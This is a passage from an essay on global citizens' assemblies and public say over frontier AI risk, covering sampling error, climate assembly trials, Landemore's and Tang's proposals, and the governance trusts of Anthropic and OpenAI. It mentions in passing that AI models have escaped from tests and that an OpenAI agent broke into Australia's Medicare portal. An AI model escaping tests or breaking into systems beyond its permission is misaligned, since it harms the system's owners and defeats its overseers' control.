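| China | 17 | 172 | almost zero |
| United States | 4 | 41 | about 1% |
| Kenya | 0.7 | 7 | about 50% |
| Norway | 0.07 | 0.7 | about 93% |

An assembly of 100 people can give a rough picture of world opinion, but it can't show what Kenyans think, since it may include only one Kenyan or none. In a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error for a share p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When opinion is evenly divided, this is about 10 percentage points for 100 people and 3 points for 1,000. The size of the world's population has practically no effect on the margin.

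Suppose 55% of the world's adults would support a strict limit on extinction risk if they had studied the question. There would still be about a 13% chance that most members of a random assembly of 100 would oppose it. With 1,000 members, the chance would be less than 0.1%. A small assembly is therefore a poor way to settle a close question, though it can reveal a large majority fairly reliably.

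The formula treats each person's answer as independent, which is doubtful after members have spent weeks talking to one another. One persuasive member or one bad expert could sway the whole group. Organisers could check for this by running several assemblies at once and comparing their conclusions. A large deliberative poll has some protection against this problem because its participants talk in many separate groups.

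### What the trials changed

The first large worldwide trial, World Wide Views on Global Warming, took place on a single day in September 2009. About 4,000 people in 38 countries met in groups of roughly 100, read the same material and voted on the same questions. Groups of that size let the organisers draw some conclusions about each country, which they couldn't do with a single assembly of 100. Around nine in ten participants thought it urgent to reach a climate agreement at the Copenhagen summit that December, but governments left without a binding treaty. The organisers repeated the exercise in 2015 with about 10,000 people in 76 countries before the Paris summit. That summit produced a treaty, but governments had been negotiating it for years, so it is hard to credit the participants with much of the result.

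In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lot wrote a declaration on the planet's future, which its organisers presented at a UN climate conference. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, praised the project. The Italian magazine Internazionale reports that a study two years later described the project's many problems. The magazine also acknowledges that the declaration had no effect, and blames politicians. That may be fair, but an assembly meant to influence politicians needs a way to do so.

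In 2020 a group led by the political theorist John Dryzek proposed a global assembly on a new technology, genome editing. An Australian citizens' jury took up the subject the following year.

The 2026 assembly on food and climate was better connected to governments. Brazil, which presided over the COP30 climate summit, launched a "Citizens' Track" in November 2025 to link local assemblies with a permanent global one. PR Newswire's *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) promised ordinary people "a direct, formal role" in climate policy. Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead* describes that role as an invitation to report back at later climate talks, including COP31, which is much less than a share in the decision.

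The members agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support. One was that at least three-quarters of public farm subsidies should reward sustainable practice. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points during the discussions, a net change of about 30 of the 105 members. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) presents this as proof that people with time and evidence "get there by themselves". Its author, Rich Wilson, works for the Iswe Foundation and has campaigned for a permanent global assembly. Evidence may well have changed members' minds, but the organisers would need a second group that heard different experts to show that the choice of experts hadn't caused the shift.

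Meta has run the largest of these exercises by a technology company. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, describes a 2022 Community Forum, run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, each asked over 1,000 people about generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep people's data. These are useful questions about a product, but Meta did not ask whether it should build a dangerous model. Siu (2025), associate director of the Stanford lab that worked with Meta, complains in *Let the Public Govern AI* that small groups still write the rules for AI behaviour behind closed doors, and cites reporting on Meta's internal guidelines.

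### What people think before they deliberate

Surveys are much cheaper than assemblies and reach more countries. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries, including Kenya, how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Americans therefore worry more than people in most of the surveyed countries about a technology their government is trying hard to speed up, which is a reason to ask people as well as their governments.

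But someone who tells a pollster she is worried about AI in daily life may be thinking of her job or her children's homework. Her answer doesn't show what chance of extinction she would accept in return for new medicines, which she may never have considered. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) makes a similar point about American polls on regulation, which he thinks indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals.

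To find out what deliberation changes, organisers would have to ask people about extinction risk before and after a briefing. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, expected a permanent global assembly to start work on AI in early 2026, but the assembly that met then dealt with food and climate. The 29-point change on farming suggests that opinions on AI could also move a long way, though it doesn't indicate in which direction. People might become more cautious after learning that models have escaped from tests, or less cautious after learning what the models could do for medicine.

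### Which decisions suit an assembly

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post from August 2026, gives an assembly two main jobs: saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear for the sake of those values, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. These jobs suit an assembly because members have time to think and don't need to understand a model's inner workings.

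Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave residents a similar job in 1976. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for splicing DNA from one species into another, and the mayor feared a plague. The city convened a board of ordinary residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, they let the research go ahead under safeguards much like those scientists had already proposed. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) credits these rules with attracting the city's biotechnology industry, though companies might have come for the universities anyway. The case shows that people without specialist training can judge a technical risk and produce workable rules. It also illustrates the boundary problem, because an escaped germ could have spread across the river to Boston, whose residents had no place on the board.

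Citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing incidents. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, someone had to work out quickly from the server's records what the agent had done. A hundred people chosen by lot would need weeks to learn what to look for, and showing them the details might help someone repeat the attack.

In an emergency, an assembly couldn't meet in time to decide whether to shut down a data centre that hospitals also depend on, but it could say beforehand what officials may do and at whose expense. It could then meet again to judge whether the officials had followed those instructions.

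Setting acceptable risk is hard to separate from expert work in this way, because whoever estimates a model's risk largely decides whether it passes. An assembly would therefore also need a say in who makes the estimates and what evidence they must publish. If two teams of experts disagreed, the assembly could sensibly hear from both and decide how much caution their disagreement called for, without deciding which team was right.

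### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that citizens chosen by lot should help govern AI. By August 2026, Landemore thought there might not be time for a full worldwide process, and she proposed a three-tier process that would still produce something usable if the later tiers came too late.

In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what the technology should do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a short draft "constitution" for AI that keeps regional differences visible. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft together online, with AI facilitators, and correct it. In the third, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed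 into a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the first tier. Chatbot users aren't a representative sample, and if people who distrust AI avoid chatbots, even asking a billion users would miss them. The models that summarise the answers may also distort them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the answers of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent in 88 countries. The companies whose conduct is in question would also own the chatbots used to consult the public. She hopes that the slower tiers, with the UN convening the final assembly, would correct these problems.

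This plan would suit some questions better than others. Landemore writes that world leaders need to protect people from extinction, but she most emphasizes the further question of what AI is for. People can tell a chatbot what they want from a technology. Deciding how much danger the benefits justify takes more thought, and an AI company has an obvious interest in how its chatbot explains the danger. That decision seems better left to the second and third tiers.

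The finished text would have about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but campaigners and governments have cited for decades. Landemore adds that governments and companies that refused to take part could lose access to chips or joint safety research. But the states that have the chips, including the United States, would have to agree to withhold them.

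### An assembly as a witness

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a different role for an assembly. Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister. They start from the fact that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say they want to slow down but fear their rivals, while the American and Chinese governments fear each other.

They compare this to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag and go after hares only when they stop trusting one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If the chance that the other country slows down is p, slowing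 down is worth 4p on average, so it is the better choice only when p is above three-quarters. Each country would therefore slow down without being forced if it were confident enough that the other would too.

Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. But evaluators that a company brings in to apply its own thresholds won't reassure its competitors, let alone a foreign government. So Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

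The argument depends on the game being a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each country would do better by racing even if it were certain the other would slow down, so a witness couldn't help. President Trump's remark that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up" suggests he may see the race this way. Landemore and Tang reply in effect that a lead is worth less than it seems if the race might ruin the leader too. That is plausible, but the argument works only if the governments believe it.

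It is also unclear how much a lay assembly would add to verification. Its members couldn't tell whether a company was training a model in secret, so they would have to rely on the evaluators. They could be more useful if they chose the thresholds instead of the companies and questioned the evaluators in public. The US government might doubt the independence of an assembly with 17 members from China and four from the United States, particularly if the Chinese members had reason to fear their own government. The Chinese government might have similar doubts about an assembly with wealthy Western funders.

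### A Citizens' Track at the UN

The third proposal builds on the climate trials and is meant to give ordinary people a place in the UN's new Dialogue on AI. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) reports that the proposal's supporters published a white paper on July 6, as the Dialogue opened in Geneva. They want communities to hold their own assemblies on AI, international bodies to engage with the results, and "docking points" to connect the two. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes a docking point as a place in an official process where decision-makers commit to hear and consider the assemblies' conclusions.

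Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. The short conversations would let far more people take part than a lottery for 100 seats. A group in Nairobi could discuss AI in Swahili without waiting to be selected. But people who organise such meetings are probably more interested in AI than their neighbours, so nobody could present the combined results as world opinion.

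The organisation's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also asked the UN to invite assemblies around the world to report to the Dialogue's 2027 session. In September the campaign was still designing a toolkit for these assemblies, according to the Citizens' Track on AI website. That left about eight months before the session in May, which is enough time to hold many conversations but little time to select participants through a worldwide lottery.

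### Members whom nobody elected

An assembly's members resemble the world's population, but the population hasn't authorised them to speak for it. A woman in Nairobi can't vote out the Kenyan member, if there is one. If organisers drew 105 people from all the world's adults, her chance of a seat would be about one in 55 million. She might fairly object that the all-affected principle entitles her to some influence of her own, which a seat for someone like her doesn't provide.

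The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a related objection. Deliberation is supposed to change members' minds, so by the end they no longer think like the rest of the population. Other citizens who follow the members' advice have to defer to people who now disagree with them.

Supporters can answer that we accept juries on similar terms, and that an assembly shows what people like us would probably think if we had the time. This is a good reason to take an assembly's advice seriously, but not to make it binding. In Ireland, randomly chosen citizens deliberated on same-sex marriage and abortion, and the whole electorate then made the binding decision in referendums. No worldwide referendum is available for AI, so governments would have to approve an assembly's proposals, and the woman would again depend on whatever influence her government has.

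*AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the interest in lotteries and deliberation more broadly, and argues for paying more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. An assembly disperses after a few weeks, whereas a union or a campaign can still be there when a company breaks its promises. But assemblies can have effects after they end. Anna Mbabazi, a Ugandan farmer who took part in the food and climate assembly, went home and started a similar conversation in her village.

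### Who sets the question?

Goodin's point about agendas applies here too, because organisers can influence the result by choosing the question, the briefing and the experts. An assembly asked only how to share AI's benefits has no chance to say that the technology isn't worth the danger. One that hears only about extinction may forget the people who would go without treatment if AI were delayed.

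The question for the food and climate assembly began "What changes, if any", so members could at least answer that none were needed. Organisers of an AI assembly could go further by letting members call their own experts and add options. Critics of AI companies and people who favour faster progress could write the briefing together. Somebody would still have to choose these writers, but members would have some reason to trust a text that both sides had signed.

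### Who has to act on the result?

A government can legally ignore a citizens' assembly's recommendations. In November 2026, about 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, after discussions that included AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission said the proposals will inform its work. The citizens at least knew who would receive their advice, but the Commission does not have to follow it.

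*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, in Tech Policy Press, proposes a way to give such advice more force. A representative council of 100 Americans would train for three months and then select three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave. The federal government would use its purchasing power to encourage companies to adopt them. Companies could refuse, but they would risk losing the government as a customer.

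The same method could work across borders. Governments could agree to buy AI services only from companies that respect a risk limit chosen by a global assembly, or governments could at least promise to publish their reasons whenever they reject the assembly's advice. Like a sales ban, the purchasing rule would put more pressure on a company if European governments adopted it than if Kenya did, and it wouldn't affect a model kept for internal use.

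## What AI companies owe the people they expose to risk

A company that keeps a model for its own use has no buyers to lose, so a purchasing rule can't stop it from taking risks with that model. People abroad might do better to claim a say in the company's own decisions, but they can do so only if the principles about who should share in a government's decisions also apply to private firms. Fung and Gray note that Goodin limits the all-affected principle to governments. He would presumably give the woman in Nairobi a vote on the laws that bind the company, but no special say within the company.

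### Members and outsiders

In *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, Gould (2024) applies the principle to firms but gives workers and outsiders different rights. She sees a firm as a common activity, in which people work together towards shared goals. Its workers are its members, so they should have equal rights to decide what it does and, ideally, to choose its managers. Outsiders have a right to "democratic input" if a decision could seriously affect their ability to enjoy their basic human rights. Input might mean a hearing or representation, but managers have to hear from outsiders rather than imagine what they want.

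A chance of extinction easily meets this threshold, but it is less clear how much input that would give the woman in Nairobi. Gould reserves full rights of participation mainly for outsiders who can expect a decision to affect them more than it affects the people making it. An AI company's managers would die in the same catastrophe, so the danger alone doesn't give the woman more at stake than they have. They also stand to gain far more from a release than she does. That arguably gives them more at stake, but it seems a poor reason to give her less of a say.

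Gould expects outsiders to use much of their influence through bodies above the firm. She would like workers' associations to elect these bodies, but in the near term she expects them to be regulators under elected governments. This would work only if corporate lobbyists lost their power over the regulators.

The political theorist Terry Macdonald agrees that companies can owe outsiders influence, but in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* (2024) she argues that people should have it wherever it gives them real power, which may not be within the company that causes the harm. She thinks corporate consultations commonly turn into public relations because companies aren't equipped to serve most of the interests of the communities they affect. If a company would accept stricter environmental standards but lacks the expertise to write them, its neighbours may do better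 in a joint body with governments and campaign groups. If the company doesn't want the standards, they may do better helping to build a regulator that can put pressure on it.

This is sensible advice, but AI differs from her example because a company always knows how to keep a model switched off, even though it may not know how to make it safe. It can therefore serve the woman's most important interest without anyone's help. Under Macdonald's test, the companies most hostile to outsiders also seem to owe the least, since a seat inside them would achieve the least. Macdonald could reply that the claim then moves to a regulator, but that helps only if the woman can reach a regulator with power over the company.

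### Private association and public law

One objection is that a company is a private association. Hayward (2024), in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, describes critics who think only an association's members should decide what it does. Some add that members can fulfil their duties to outsiders by considering the outsiders' interests, without giving them a voice.

Freedom of association protects the choice of whom to work with, and probably most choices about what to make, but it doesn't cover endangering other people. A shooting club may choose its members and its rifles, but it can't put its targets in front of a public road. A corporation is also less private than a club because, as Gould points out, it operates under a charter or other legal recognition from the public. The law usually protects its investors from losing more than they put in, even if the company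 does far more damage. The public that grants these advantages can reasonably attach conditions to them. For Anthropic, however, that public is the roughly one million people of Delaware.

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues, among other things, that these calls don't answer a demand for legitimation, that they duplicate existing institutions, and that participation uses a lot of resources.

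The all-subjected principle supports the first objection, since an AI company does not give the public orders. The reply, as argued earlier, is that a company can dominate people without commanding them.

The objection about duplication is persuasive for most uses of AI. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the country's legislature can already regulate the bank, so the company that built the model doesn't need its own public process. But no institution that represents the woman in Nairobi has much power over a laboratory in California.

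The largest companies could easily afford to pay for public participation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, puts the company's cash at $131 billion. The demand on the public's time is a more serious problem. If every adult in the world spent an hour on each release, each release would take more than 600,000 years of people's time. This is a good reason to consult a sample of the public, and only on decisions that could be catastrophic.

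In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible at first but based on misconceptions. They also acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. Which meaning companies adopt matters a good deal for the woman in Nairobi, because they have mostly asked people what they want from a product.

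### What companies have asked the public

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to prototype ways to ask the public about the use of AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. Its immediate product was a set of consultation methods, and the programme gave the public no power over what OpenAI built.

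The same year, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a model, then trained a model on it. Landemore reports that in some areas this model gave less biased answers than the company's standard model, whose principles Anthropic's staff had written. This result is more impressive than a report on what people said, because the public's answers changed how a real model behaved. The experiment showed that the public could help write the rules, but when Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, a small internal team had written it, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

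In 2025, before it published that constitution, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews took a week and covered 70 languages. Landemore cites them as evidence that companies can already consult the world and lack only the will to do it. But the interviews were consultation at most, because users gained no right to have Anthropic act on their answers.

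A random sample of 81,000 people would have a margin of error of only about 0.3 percentage points, but the interviews reached only people who already used Claude. Suppose, with invented figures, that one adult in ten uses a company's chatbot, and that 70% of users but only 40% of other adults would accept a certain risk. A perfect survey of users would find 70% support, and the company would wrongly conclude that most adults accept the risk, when only 43% do.

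Consulting a representative sample doesn't give people a say over a risk if the company never asks them about it. It is reasonable for a company to ask its users how a chatbot should talk about religion, because anyone who dislikes the result can use a different one. But a person in Nairobi can't opt out of a one in ten thousand chance of extinction. The company would have to ask her, before the decision, whether the benefits justify that chance. In its Community Forums, Meta asked people how its products should work, but it left this question out too.

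The interviews did show that a company can question many people quickly. It could use the same system to ask people outside its customer base about a risk, if local organisations recruited them and independent experts wrote the briefing. That would answer the complaint that there is never time to consult anyone, though a week of separate interviews wouldn't give people much chance to learn from one another.

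*Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ladder of citizen participation, which the planner Sherry Arnstein devised in 1969 to distinguish real power from token involvement. The paper's version has four tiers. Optional surveys and feedback forms are on the lowest, where people are mainly consumers. On the second, a company takes some account of users' views but keeps control of the process. The right the paper proposes goes further and includes a part in setting "risk thresholds", so the woman in Nairobi could use it to ask for a lower limit on the danger she faces.

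Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's public consultations, gives a plausible account of why the early experiments changed so little. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), he writes that many people saw them as "nice to have", which made them easy to separate from core governance. He wants the public to define values and priorities and experts to put them into practice, and suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from giving input to providing oversight. The council would need the power to make the company answer to it in order to provide that oversight.

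### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains well why the public needs protection from companies like Anthropic. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and so can't charge for the harm it suffers. The harms the paper discusses include "fundamental threats to humanity". Under ordinary corporate law, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so directors have strong reasons to put stockholders first.

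Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors weigh investors' returns against other interests. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes the company's promise to balance those returns against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", among other things. The woman in Nairobi is surely one of these people. But she can't elect the directors, remove them, or sue them for getting the balance wrong, so all she gets from the promise is that the directors will consider her interests.

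Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make the company's directors answer to people other than investors. It has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023. Anthropic says existing trustees now select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The people the trust is meant to benefit have no part in choosing or removing the trustees.

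The trustees' main power is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss Amodei themselves, but they could replace directors who refused to. In 2023 Anthropic also gave the trust the right to be notified of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, which would be a much stronger power than being notified.

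Electing a majority of directors may not be enough to stop a release. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. But *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), reports that one of the trust's four seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and the chief executive, Amodei, had the power to break ties. If the trust's three had wanted to stop a release and the other three hadn't, Amodei would have decided. The trust could fix this by filling the seat.

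The share sale may weaken the trust. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's account that needs confirmation, says the trust will elect three of the seven directors. It will also nominate a fourth, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must consent. If this is right, the trust won't be able to choose a majority of the board over the founders' objections.

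Anthropic's seven co-founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Anthropic's 2023 design already let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company reasonably wanted a way to correct an experiment that might go wrong. But as loops notes, the trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't examine the details.

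None of these accounts describes the trust removing a director or blocking a release. It may still have had influence, since directors who know that trustees can remove them may be more careful, and a private warning would leave no public trace. But the woman in Nairobi can't tell whether the trust is working quietly or doing nothing. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

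Opening the trust to outsiders would be easier than opening Congress to them, because it wouldn't require amending the US Constitution. The trustees could let a global citizens' assembly nominate two of the five trustees, and promise to appoint anyone it nominated who had no conflict of interest. People abroad would then have a small share of control over who directs the company, subject to whatever power the founders have to overrule the trust.

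HeadTopics reports that Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard expects, 5% would be worth $75 billion, or about $9 for each person alive. If we value a death at $1 million, as in the earlier example, $9 would compensate someone for roughly a one in 110,000 chance of dying. A fund could do a great deal of good, especially in poor countries, but a gift doesn't entitle the giver to choose how much danger the recipients face.

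### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI also has a body that is supposed to put humanity's interests first. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's board chooses its own members. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, a safety committee of that board can halt a model's release. This power is more direct than the power to replace directors, and public officials helped secure it, though those officials answer only to voters in two American states.

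OpenAI's nonprofit has publicly used its control over the company once. In November 2023 its board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

The employees may have been right about Altman, but their success complicates the hope that workplace democracy will protect outsiders, because many of them held a financial stake in the company. Gould recognizes the general problem and says that a worker-run firm would have the same duties to distant people as any other firm.

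Cases in which the foundation stopped a model are harder to find. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems gave the public explanation. That doesn't show whether the foundation's committee had any part in the decision.

### Evaluators inside the company

Trustees and board committees depend on managers to tell them how dangerous a model is. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate on the same aim. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will host the evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic later went somewhat further than that when it decided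 to delay a training run.

The value of an embedded evaluator's findings to outsiders depends on who receives them. Suppose she finds that a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, when managers had estimated one in a million. If she may tell only the managers, the woman in Nairobi learns nothing. If she may also tell the trustees, they can threaten to replace directors who ignore her. If she may publish the figure before the release, journalists and foreign governments can object in time. She would control the release only if the company needed her approval, and even then she would be acting for people who hadn't chosen her.

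An evaluator's independence matters as much as her access. If she needs the company to renew her contract, she has a reason to soften her findings, and managers who dislike them may be able to replace her. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI. They might trust experts less if the industry had hired them.

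Altman and Amodei have both said that companies shouldn't decide everything themselves, but the arrangements inside the companies give outsiders less say than those statements suggest. When Anthropic announced its trust, it said it expected its own board to "make the decisions of consequence on the path to transformative AI". According to Mowshowitz, the company now claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Managers who believe that will find it hard to let anyone slow them down, even if they sincerely want outside supervision.

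Hayward's main argument helps explain this difficulty. She thinks supporters of the all-affected principle pay too much attention to decisions and too little to the conditions that shape them. In twentieth-century Detroit, parents looking for good schools and officials serving their constituents helped keep the schools segregated, often without any single decision to blame. In 1974 the Supreme Court refused to extend a desegregation plan across school district boundaries without proof that particular decisions had caused the segregation or that officials had drawn the boundaries to promote it. Hayward objects that the ruling ignored most of the causes.

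AI companies similarly say that their rivals set the pace. If so, a seat on Anthropic's board would help the woman in Nairobi less than a say over the rules all the companies compete under. Competition doesn't fully excuse individual companies, since Anthropic has shown that it can delay a training run. But it does support Gould's and Macdonald's view that outsiders often need a place in bodies above the firm.

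Amodei's second step, coordination across the industry, could create such a body. If the chief executives agreed among themselves on a slower pace, everyone might be safer, but the same few people would still choose the pace. People abroad would have a say only if the agreement gave their representatives a role in setting the limits and a way to object when a company wanted to exceed them.
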